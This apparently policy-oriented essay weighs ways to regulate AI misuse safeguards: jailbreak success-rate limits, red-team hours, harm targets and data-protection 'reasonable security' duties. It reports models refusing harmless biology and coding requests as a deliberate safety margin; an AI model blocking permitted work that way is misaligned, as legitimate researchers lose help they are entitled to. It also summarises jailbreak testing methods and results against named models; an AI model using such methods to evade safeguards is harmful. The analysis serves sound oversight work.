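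A few hours of testing is also a very small sample. If an expert has a constant chance of success in each hour and finds a single jailbreak after 7 hours, the 95% confidence interval for the average time runs from about 2 hours to over 270. By the same rule of three, a tester would need about 300 hours without a success to show that the average exceeds 100 hours. The assumption of a constant chance is also doubtful, because people run out of ideas or have sudden insights. Finally, the measurement covers only the first discovery, and once someone publishes a jailbreak that took 7 hours to find, the next attacker can copy it in a few minutes.

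### GovAI's proposal for a common standard

In June 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, the most developed plan so far for making such measurements comparable. The paper addresses the lack of an agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work, how they compare across companies, or how much stronger they should become as models improve. It makes seven recommendations, grouped under four principles.

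GovAI first wants developers to report results on shared benchmarks, so that companies can be compared. The results would be broken down by category of biological risk and reported together with how often the safeguards block harmless requests. The breakdown would expose a model that refuses questions about one kind of biological agent but answers questions about another, which an overall average can hide. Developers would also report robustness in a standard form, covering how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once they have. A jailbroken model that gives vague or wrong answers is less dangerous than one that keeps its full ability. But the AI Security Institute found that the answers its testers extracted were nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's.

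GovAI next recommends assessing each major deployment separately instead of giving one verdict per model. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Anthropic released Fable to the public with heavy safeguards and Mythos to a small group of vetted partners with fewer. A single score for the underlying model would not describe either deployment.

Developers often sort models into capability tiers and attach a set of safeguards to each tier, but models in the same tier may give attackers quite different amounts of uplift. GovAI therefore also recommends that developers specify how the requirements rise within a tier as uplift grows. It further recommends that they report how they reassess their safeguards after new findings. The remaining recommendations are meant to protect legitimate science. As models become more useful in the laboratory, developers would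 set up trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers and add other oversight wherever they relaxed the model's own restrictions.

GovAI acknowledges that all this is incomplete, because current evaluations focus on model-level safeguards and miss access controls and monitoring after release. Its preliminary framework lists questions about the whole set of safeguards and sketches how evaluators could combine the answers into composite "safeguard levels". Each level would indicate whether a deployment's safeguards are adequate against a particular kind of attacker, such as a lone novice or a well-funded group.

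The seven recommendations are mostly about measuring and reporting, and they don't specify how good a safeguard must be. The composite levels come closer to a legal target. They would also address the complaint that a success rate doesn't reflect account closures, since good monitoring could count towards the level. But someone would have to decide how much monitoring makes up for a weak filter, and a developer that narrowly missed a level could dispute that judgement more easily than a count of failures. The reporting recommendations are useful regardless, because a legislature can't sensibly choose a limit until developers measure the same thing.

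### The cost to legitimate users

A developer can meet any limit on attack success by refusing every question about biology, which is why GovAI asks for false-positive rates. If one biology request in 100,000 were malicious, even a filter that wrongly blocked only 1% of legitimate requests would turn away about 1,000 of them for every malicious request it could stop.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test that counts both failures to refuse dangerous prompts and refusals of harmless ones. Biologists wrote 542 prompts. A model should refuse 249 of them for everyone, refuse 149 for everyone except verified researchers, and always answer the remaining 144, which are harmless. Among 52 models, the share of dangerous prompts refused ranged from under 10% to nearly 100%. Almost every model answered almost every harmless prompt, and the lowest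 share answered was 75%. The harmless prompts that cautious models refused were mostly on subjects close to dangerous ones. A developer can therefore make a weak model refuse many more dangerous prompts before ordinary users notice.

That test did not include jailbreaks, and the trade-off is harsher when attackers disguise what they want. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, because an attacker's slightly disguised request may look like one of them. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many users complained. After researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026)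 reports a similar problem in biology. Two methods of restricting access distinguished harmful requests from closely matched harmless ones, but neither stayed within a preset 20% limit on the harmless ones.

A legal limit on the success rate of jailbreak attacks would push every developer to refuse more borderline requests, and most of the resulting harm to science and medicine would fall on people other than the developers. A second limit, on refusals of legitimate requests, would curb these extra refusals. It would also require an official list of requests that a model ought to answer, and biologists will disagree about which borderline requests belong on it.

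### Whether either number could be law

A firm should be able to find out in advance what the law forbids. Fable 5 shows what can happen when it can't. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, the US government imposed export controls on it because of the Amazon report. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic said that much weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities and that the jailbreak was minor. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but there was no published standard to test it against. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, officials improvised and raised their concerns informally.

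A published success-rate limit would have given the firm clear notice, because a developer can run the official test before release. A target in hours gives less notice, because the result depends on whom the regulator hires. Anthropic and its partners prefer to grade each jailbreak. Anthropic's draft scale runs from 0 to 4 and combines how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. This would help officials decide how urgently to act, but if the scale were used as a legal limit, a developer's compliance could change when a competitor released a better tool. In one of Anthropic's own examples, a jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell, a famous software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every scanner now detects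 the flaw.

The test must also give roughly the same result whoever runs it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, say that developers routinely withhold the prompts, scoring rules and protocols that an outsider would need to repeat a safety test. An official test could standardize these, but the model itself could still change. During the three months in which SecureBio finished its study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% after Google changed its safeguards, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became more permissive. A result therefore applies only to a particular version on a particular date. Targets set in hours have this problem too, and they are also harder to retest because an expert who has already found a jailbreak will remember it.

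Publishing the whole test would tell developers what is required and make the test easier to repeat, but it would also let them tune their filters to it, much as Volkswagen tuned its engines to the laboratory emissions test. Timm and colleagues expect attacks copied word for word from public sources to work less well, since developers patch the ones that circulate widely. They instead combined known techniques into a space of more than 100 million possible attacks and drew 1,000 at random. A regulator could publish the techniques and the pass mark, then make a fresh draw for each test. Developers would know which techniques they had to resist but not the exact attacks, and the easiest way to pass would be to build a filter that works across the whole space. An hours target is harder to tune to because a human attacker can change approach.

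Both numbers lose their meaning as attacks improve. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the majority had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An agency could keep adding new attacks to the test, but each update would put some developers out of compliance without their having changed anything, and the law would have to give them time to catch up.

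### A minimum test for every model

A numerical target is easiest to defend as a minimum standard rather than as the line between safe and unsafe. A regulator could set a test that any competently protected model passes, and treat failure as proof of a serious defect. Timm and colleagues propose this in their FAR.AI Minimal Standard. Their test covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber misuse, and uses only accessible techniques, mostly from public sources. They count an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of a domain's 72 harmful requests.

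In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested four leading models, trying 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-chosen attacks on each. Grok 4.5 had 63 universal jailbreaks in the random set and 385 in the expert-chosen set, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 18 and 231. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had none in either. Two companies have therefore shown that a commercial product can meet the standard, and Timm and colleagues say the necessary defences are publicly documented. This weakens the usual objection that regulators would be demanding the impossible. A common minimum would also address a problem that no developer can solve alone, since an attacker who fails against one model can try another.

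The coarse pass mark tolerates errors that would make a 0.1% limit unworkable. If the judge wrongly flags 2.3% of safe answers, a safe model will have one or two false failures in 72 requests, far fewer than the 54 that make a universal jailbreak. The judge also misses about a quarter of real successes, which favours the developer because an attack probably has to work on nearly every request to reach 75%. A regulator could also demonstrate a breach in court by running the jailbreak again, as long as the developer had preserved that version of the model. The burden of proof would matter much less than in a dispute over a fraction of a per cent.

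The test is easy to run and repeat because its attacks are fixed and do not adapt to the model's replies, but serious attackers do adapt. Random sampling can also miss many universal jailbreaks. By the rule of three, finding none in 1,000 attacks suggests that they make up less than about 0.3% of the space, which could still be about 300,000 in a space of 100 million. The scoring does not check whether the answers are accurate. A model that refused every question would pass, so a version written into law would need a set of legitimate requests that the model must answer.

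Developers, and perhaps courts, might treat the minimum as sufficient. GPT-5.6 Sol passed every part of FAR.AI's test, but according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, a universal jailbreak has got the same model to help with cyberattacks. A law could treat failing such a test as a breach without accepting a pass as a defence. The developer would then still have to look for stronger attacks and respond when someone found one.

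## Setting a target for the harm that remains

A jailbreak does harm only if someone can use the answer. A regulator who wants to prevent attacks could therefore limit the expected harm and let the developer decide how to stay under the limit. The developer could build a better filter, remove pathogen research from the training text, or check customers' identities so that fewer attackers get an account. If the regulator instead limited the attack success rate, the developer would get credit mainly for the filter. That rate also doesn't measure how much the model could help an attacker.

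### From attempts to expected harm

To set a limit on harm, the regulator has to put numbers on the chain of factors behind residual risk and multiply them:

Expected extra harm per year = attempts per year × bypass rate × added chance of success × severity

The bypass rate is the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, and severity is the damage that a successful attack does.

Suppose that 20 people a year make a serious attempt at a biological attack, that 30% of them get past the safeguards, and that the model's help raises their chance of success from 2% to 3%. The model then adds 20 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.06 expected attacks a year, or about one every 17 years. If the average attack killed 1,000 people, the model would add 60 expected deaths a year.

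Halving the bypass rate to 15% halves the expected number of extra attacks to 0.03. If the number of attempts then doubles to 40, the figure returns to 0.06, even though the safeguards are better. A developer could therefore exceed a harm limit because a new extremist movement appeared. The public would be in more danger, but the developer can't control how many attackers there are and probably doesn't know the number.

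Errors in the chain also multiply. If each of the first three estimates is too low by a factor of three, the result is too low by a factor of 27, and the true figure is about 1.6 extra attacks a year. The quantities may depend on one another. People skilled enough to defeat the safeguards may need the model's help least, in which case multiplying the averages overstates the risk. This may no longer hold once someone publishes a jailbreak that novices can copy.

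### Limits for reactors, aircraft and workplaces

Regulators of other dangerous technologies have set numerical limits on risk for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a safety goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from all other accidents. If other accidents kill 5 in every 10,000 people a year, reactor accidents should add a yearly risk of no more than 5 in 10 million. A second goal sets the same percentage for cancer deaths.

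Accident statistics are enough to calculate that limit, but reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to check compliance by counting deaths. Engineers instead estimate the risk by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. These estimates can change a great deal. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group that campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, compared two Tennessee plants with the same basic design and owner. The owner originally calculated that one plant was about 13 times as likely as the other to have an accident, and later recalculations reduced the ratio to two.

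Aviation has a stricter target and better data. American rules require catastrophic failures of aircraft systems to be "extremely improbable", which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interprets as about one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces this figure to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems. That gave a target of one per 10 million flight hours for all system failures together. They assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the target equally among them.

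Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, but manufacturers can measure how often individual parts fail. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation depends on the failures being independent, so the FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. It treats several failures as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent.

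The independence assumption is much weaker for AI safeguards, because an attacker looks for one trick that defeats several layers at once. The FAA's guidance excludes sabotage from the external events that manufacturers must consider, and it limits numerical targets to "statistically controllable" hazards. For design errors in complex systems, where exhaustive testing may be impossible, it recommends a disciplined development process. For some cabin safety equipment, the FAA could not define suitable evacuation scenarios or estimate their probability, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests. A regulator of misuse safeguards would face the same difficulty with nearly every scenario.

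Britain sets limits on the risk to individuals. Risktec, a risk consultancy, gives the usual maximum as a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. A risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable" for both. Between the maximum and that level, a company must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, first chose the limit for workers because it was close to the risk people in the most dangerous jobs already faced. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces this three-part scheme to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. Other British industries use the same approach but not always the same limits, according to the version of that document published by ONR, the nuclear regulator.

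The HSE could base its limit on death rates because people die at work every year. No comparable record exists of AI-assisted biological attacks.

### Risk thresholds for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines whether AI companies and regulators should adopt risk thresholds, which are limits on how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, a developer might have to keep a model from raising the yearly chance of a biological attack by more than 0.01 percentage points. Developers more often use capability thresholds, which define what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. They can test capabilities more reliably than they can estimate risk. But if they set a capability threshold without estimating risk, they may unknowingly tolerate far more expected harm from cyberattacks than from biological weapons, or the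 reverse.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how a capability could lead to harm. They would use this to estimate how capable a model could be before the risk exceeded the limit, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. Decisions about releasing a model would depend mainly on its capabilities. Risk estimates would inform those decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates become more reliable.

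Setting the limit in advance prevents a company from seeing the risk estimate and then declaring that amount of risk acceptable. The company could still adjust the estimate until it fell below the limit. To make this harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it. They also point out that the necessary information is split between developers, who know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence on who might attack and with what resources.

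Somebody also has to choose the number, and the limits used in other industries vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. If there were 20 attempts a year, and AI help raised each one's chance of success by one percentage point, a developer could meet even the loosest of these limits only if no more than 1 attacker in 200,000 got past its safeguards. Nobody could verify such a rate with current tests. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because such limits often cover a single site or activity, whereas people use an AI model all over the world. A government would probably have to accept a higher number for AI and defend it publicly.

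### Turning red-team hours into a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate the whole chain. It presents a safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant, similar to the safety cases written for British oil platforms. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who each spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

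Clymer and colleagues track red-teamers' progress over time instead of using a single bypass rate. They assume that safeguards work mainly by slowing attackers down, so that some give up before they succeed. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get answers, and the developer records how many requests each red-teamer has got answered after each hour of work. Repeatedly banning the red-teamers' accounts would disrupt the test, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A separate team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

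The developer then converts time into risk:

Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. Suppose an attacker is willing to spend 100 days, and an unprotected assistant would give them a 3% chance of success in that time. If evading the safeguards takes 40 of those days, only 60 remain for the weapon, and the chance might fall to 2%. The developer calculates the total risk with the safeguarded assistant and with no assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds.

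Under the safety case, the developer also keeps testing after release. If it predicts that the risk will exceed the limit, it must improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden collapse of the safeguards to see whether a month was soon enough. With their example figures, the risk took three months to reach the limit, because novices need a long time to carry out an attack. The method would not work for attacks that take only a few days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem.

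They call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer could make them all conservative. For instance, the simulation assumes that publishing a jailbreak does not change the number of attempts, but news of a working jailbreak might encourage more people to try. The safety case also relies on experts to confirm that the assistant adds significant risk only by helping novices, so a developer would need a separate argument if its model could also help a well-funded group.

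### What it takes to measure uplift

Red-teaming can show how long the safeguards delay an attacker, but not how much the model's help improves the attacker's chance of success. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial designed to measure that uplift in 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks modeled on building a virus from its genetic sequence.

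Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the core sequence of three tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, and a survey of biology experts and professional-level forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. But the participants with AI got further through most of the procedures. Pooling the results of all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

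A regulator could not calculate a precise risk from this. The confidence interval for AI's effect on the core sequence's success rate runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 11. With 20 attempts and a 30% bypass rate, an 11-point rise would mean about 0.66 extra attacks a year, more than ten times the figure in the earlier example. A trial would need roughly 10,000 people in each group to reliably detect a one-point rise from 6.6%. Even a trial that large would not measure the chance of an attack if its participants, like those in this one, did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project.

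The result also became outdated quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was still running, and Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the experiment ended. In November, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reported in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* what they and colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND had found in the participants' transcripts and notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right pieces, but many had requested several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

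Their success rate of 41% suggests that both bad advice and a lack of practical skill held the novices back. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that the 2025 models made, so a new trial could find more uplift. A regulator who relied on the first trial would therefore risk setting the limit for today's models using evidence about much weaker ones.

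### Rare attacks and shifting baselines

If a law limited each model to 0.06 extra attacks a year, a developer would need 50 years without an attack to show compliance from the record alone, by the rule of three. A model that exceeded the limit tenfold would still have about a 55% chance (e⁻⁰·⁶) of causing no attacks in its first year. Waiting for evidence of harm would therefore expose the public to the danger the limit is supposed to prevent.

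Even an attack would not prove that the model had caused harm, because the attacker might have succeeded without it. If the model's help raises the chance of success from 2% to 3%, two of every three successful attackers who received that help would have succeeded anyway. A court that required proof that the model was more likely than not the cause would reject every claim based on these figures alone, even though the model caused a third of the successful attacks. Chat logs might show that a particular attacker depended on a particular answer, but the record would be much less clear if the attacker had used three companies' models, a textbook and a video.

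Setting a target also requires deciding what to compare the model with. Where a danger already exists without the model, Koessler and colleagues recommend limiting marginal risk, the increase that the model causes. They would measure this increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. But they note that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include existing AI models.

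Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI, 3% with the models already on sale, and 3.5% with a new one. The new model adds 2.5 percentage points compared with a world without AI, but only half a point compared with existing models. If the law compares new models with existing ones, ten successive releases could each add half a point, or five points in total, without any developer breaking the rule. Developers could also excuse their own risk-taking by pointing to what they expect from competitors. If the law instead compares new models with a world without AI, a developer may have to withhold a model that makes little difference because attackers can already get similar help elsewhere.

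A regulator could avoid the gradual increase by fixing the baseline at a particular date, or by setting one limit for the whole industry and dividing it among developers. Both require everyone to measure uplift the same way. Providers' baselines still differ, so GovAI has recommended a standard format for reporting biological uplift to the EU's AI Office.

### Using a rough estimate

Despite these problems, a rough estimate can still help a regulator compare safeguards, because some unknowns affect every option equally. Suppose 10% of attackers normally get past a model's safeguards, but all of them do while a public jailbreak is working, which happens for eight weeks a year. The average bypass rate is then about 24%. A better filter that halves the normal rate to 5% reduces the average only to about 20%. Fixing public jailbreaks faster, so that they work for only one week a year, reduces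 it to about 12%.

Faster repair is the better investment here whether there are 2 attackers a year or 200, and whether an attack would kill 10 people or 10,000. This could change if public jailbreaks were rarer, or if the repair let through other attacks. But developers and regulators can learn about both from tests and incident reports, which is much easier than counting would-be terrorists. The calculation can also show which missing fact matters most, and so which experiment to fund next.

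The nuclear and workplace regulators have used their numbers in a similar way. The NRC's staff describe its safety goal statement as "not a regulation", although it has influenced later rules and decisions about whether existing plants need improvements. According to Brightmine's *R2P2*, an article on the HSE's methods, the published British criteria explain how the regulator reaches its own decisions and are not instructions to companies. Aviation comes closest to a binding harm target, since the term "extremely improbable" is in the law. But the one-in-a-billion figure is guidance, and a manufacturer that meets it can still fail to comply if experience shows that the failure in question can happen.

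A harm target for AI misuse therefore works better as a guide to setting other duties than as a duty itself. A government could decide how much added risk it will accept, use its own intelligence to estimate the number of attackers, and work out which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. The law would then require those safeguards. It could also require developers to estimate the remaining risk, show their calculations, and act within a fixed time when new evidence raises the estimate. The EU's Code of Practice includes a version of this approach in which developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. A regulator can prove a breach of such duties without proving how many attacks would have occurred.

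The limit could still bind a developer directly if the developer's own estimate exceeded it and the developer released the model anyway, because the regulator would not have to prove that the estimate was right. Such a rule would give developers a strong reason to produce low estimates, so the regulator itself would have to specify the number of attackers and the baseline, and have independent experts check the rest of the estimate.

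## Reasonable-security duties in data protection law

Companies that hold personal data also face attackers who keep looking for new ways in, and no company can keep all of them out. For about 20 years, regulators and courts have decided whether a hacked company is at fault, usually by asking whether its security was "reasonable" or "appropriate". Unlike a harm target, this standard doesn't require anyone to estimate how many attacks would otherwise have happened.

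### Security appropriate to the risk

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most organisations that handle information about people in the EU, and Britain kept its own version after Brexit. Article 32, *Security of processing*, applies mainly to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

The controller must first assess what could go wrong, how likely it is, and how badly it would affect the people concerned. It must then consider which protective measures exist and what they cost. For the available measures, the article uses the phrase "state of the art", whose meaning varies between laws. The controller must also consider what data it holds, how much, and for what purpose. Finally, it must put in place technical and organisational measures that give "a level of security appropriate to the risk". The article suggests measures such as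 encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular tests of whether the measures work, but only "as appropriate".

A florist with 500 delivery addresses might therefore need little more than strong passwords and updated software. A hospital with 500,000 patient records would probably also need encryption, limits on which staff can open a record, and constant monitoring. The hospital could reject a product that cost millions and reduced the risk only slightly, but it would struggle to justify rejecting a cheap and effective one. The article contains no formula for weighing these factors, so competent people can disagree about borderline cases.

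### The Bulgarian tax agency

In July 2019 the media revealed that hackers had broken into Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published personal data online, affecting more than 6 million people. One of them, VB, claimed about €510 because she feared that someone would misuse her data. A Sofia court dismissed her claim, partly because she hadn't proved that the agency's security was inadequate. She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU's highest court how to interpret the GDPR.

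In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. The GDPR requires controllers to manage risk, but the court noted that the regulation is not meant to eliminate it. Controllers must also be able to show that their measures were appropriate, which would make no sense if every breach were automatically unlawful.

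But the controller, not the victim, must prove that its measures were appropriate. The court reasoned that victims would otherwise find it very hard to win compensation, and that bearing the burden of proof gives controllers more reason to prevent breaches. It derived this rule from the GDPR's general principle that controllers must be able to demonstrate compliance, although its formal answer concerns claims for damages. According to the court's press release, *Cybercrime* (2023), a controller can't escape liability merely because criminals carried out the attack, and a victim's fear of misuse can itself be compensable damage.

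The ruling also prevents a controller from relying on documentation alone. A national court must examine what the measures were, how the controller applied them, and what effect they had in practice. The court may not simply adopt an expert's conclusion that the measures were appropriate. It does not always have to order an expert report, since other evidence, such as a recent review by an independent authority, may be enough. This examination goes further than checking that a company carried out the required steps, but it requires judges who can assess technical evidence.

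### Fair notice and vague orders in the United States

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has relied on a much older and broader rule, the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Since 2005, the FTC has used this ban against companies with allegedly poor cybersecurity. Nearly all the early cases ended in settlements, so for years no appeals court had decided whether such a general ban gave companies enough warning of what it required.

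Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computer systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took payment card details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. Wyndham argued that nobody had told it which security practices the law required. The Third Circuit rejected this argument in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). It held that a company need only be able to foresee that a court could find its conduct unlawful, and that the FTC Act provides a test, which is roughly whether the likely harm to consumers outweighs the benefits of the practice.

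Suppose a hotel chain faces a 10% chance each year of a data theft that would cost its guests $10 million. A firewall that halves that chance prevents $500,000 of expected losses a year. Leaving it out is hard to defend if it costs $200,000 a year, but may be lawful if it costs $2 million a year.

The judges accepted that some cases would be close but thought this one was not. The FTC had accused Wyndham of having no firewall at all at critical points and of letting at least one hotel use "micros" as both user name and password. The hackers had also used similar methods in each attack. The court thought that after the second attack it should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham that a court might find its security inadequate. The FTC had published a security guidebook in 2007 and had brought similar complaints against other companies. The court was deciding only whether the case could proceed,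 and Wyndham settled later that year, so no judge ruled on whether its security was unlawful.

The FTC had less success against LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory. Around 2005, against company policy, someone installed a file-sharing program on the billing manager's computer, and it exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up and maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information. In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit assumed without deciding that LabMD had broken the law, but cancelled the order as too vague to enforce.

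The judges imagined the FTC returning to court because LabMD's new programme lacked some feature. The FTC's expert testifies that a reasonable programme needs the feature, and an equally qualified expert for LabMD testifies that it doesn't. The order provides no basis for deciding between them, so the FTC can't prove a violation. If the judge orders LabMD to add the feature anyway, the FTC may return to demand others, and the court ends up managing the company. At the time, the penalty for violating an FTC order was up to $41,484 per violation or per day, and the judges thought it unfair to impose such penalties for disobeying an order that nobody could interpret.

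The two rulings can be reconciled because Wyndham concerned whether a broad duty can make past conduct unlawful, while LabMD concerned what a company must do next. The Eleventh Circuit indicated that the FTC could have enforced a narrow order to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs. But existing FTC orders mostly relied on evolving industry standards instead of fixed rules, and lawyer Paige Boshell wrote in *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of "Reasonable Security"* that the decision put the enforceability of those orders in doubt.

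The FTC responded by making its orders more specific. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, then head of its consumer protection bureau, described the changes in seven orders from the previous year. The orders kept the process requirement that companies run a general security programme. They also required specific safeguards, such as encryption, access controls or a system for installing software updates, to address the problems in the FTC's complaint against each company. The FTC could prove that a company lacked one of these safeguards. Outside assessors had to identify the evidence for their conclusions, and the FTC could decide every two years whether to keep approving them. A senior officer had to certify compliance each year.

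### Regulations that list the controls

Some regulators list required security controls in advance instead of waiting for a company to fail. New York's Department of Financial Services has done so since 2017 for the banks, insurers and other financial firms it licenses. Its cybersecurity regulation requires each firm to assess its own risks, but also to run a penetration test every year, encrypt sensitive data, and use multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in. Firms must report serious incidents within 72 hours and certify each year that they comply.

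Breaches of rules that require specific safeguards are comparatively easy to prove, because nobody has to decide whether a reasonable company would have used them. In 2021 the brokerage National Securities Corporation agreed to pay $3 million after the New York Department of Financial Services found that it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication and had wrongly certified that it complied with the department's cybersecurity rules.

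A list also becomes outdated. The original regulation gave text messages as an example of a second way to prove identity. Criminals learned to take over phone numbers, and the department removed the example when it amended the regulation in 2023. The regulation also lets a firm's security chief approve an alternative to multi-factor authentication that is about as secure or better. This makes the rule more flexible but brings back some of the argument about what is good enough. Such a list works mainly because most of its controls stay useful for years. A firm can also have every listed control but configure them badly, so the general duty to manage risk is still needed.

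### The fine against South Staffordshire Water

A recent British case shows how a regulator can apply a general duty by comparing a company with published guidance. South Staffordshire Water supplies about 1.6 million people in the English Midlands and Cambridge. On 11 September 2020 someone opened an attachment to a phishing email, giving an attacker access to the network of the company and its parent. The attacker apparently did nothing for 20 months before starting to move through the network in May 2022. Staff noticed only in July, when systems slowed down. The attacker stole more than 4 terabytes of data, and the personal information of 633,887 people, including some customers' bank details, appeared on the dark web.

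In May 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, fined two companies £963,900. Its *Penalty Notice to South Staffordshire Plc & South Staffordshire Water Plc* (2026) identifies four failings and compares them mainly with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency.

| Failing | What the ICO found | Advice it cited |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive access | The attacker moved across the network with one top-level administrator account | Give each account only the access it needs, and divide administrators into tiers |
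| Poor monitoring | In December 2021 a contractor was monitoring only 5% of the IT environment | Keep at least basic logs on every system |
| Obsolete software | Some devices ran Windows Server 2003, for which Microsoft had ended support in July 2015 | Stop using obsolete products |
| Unfixed weaknesses | Two important servers lacked the fix for ZeroLogon, a flaw made public in August 2020, and the company had no record of any vulnerability scans between September 2020 and May 2022 | Expect attackers to exploit any weakness they can find |

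The list doesn't include the employee's mistake or the failure to block the email. The ICO focused on the measures that should have limited the damage once the attacker was inside. It also didn't need to prove that each failing caused the breach. It accepted that the attack didn't begin with ZeroLogon, but still counted the missing fix as a failing and noted that the attacker later exploited the flaw.

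In *Fine of nearly £1m issued against South Staffordshire Plc* (2026), the ICO called the missing steps "established, widely understood and effective controls". The case was therefore easier than one about a novel attack. In *Cyber updates for your radar*, the law firm Slaughter and May observed that the ICO clearly expects companies to follow NCSC guidance, and that lawyers now often use that guidance to judge whether a company took enough care. Such guidance is not law, but it provides much of the detail that Article 32 lacks.

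The ICO judged the companies negligent and put the infringements in its "medium" category of seriousness. It cut the fine by 40%, from about £1.6 million, because they settled. They had admitted the infringements in 2023 and agreed not to appeal, so no tribunal tested the ICO's reasoning. A tribunal might have asked, for example, whether the NCSC web pages the ICO consulted in December 2025 gave the same advice in 2020.

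The fine also came nearly four years after the companies discovered the attack. The ICO's large fines usually follow a breach, although it says that companies must not wait for one to improve their security. Slaughter and May counted six GDPR fines by the ICO in 2025, totalling over £20 million, and at least five of them followed cyber-attacks.

### Applying the same test to a jailbroken model

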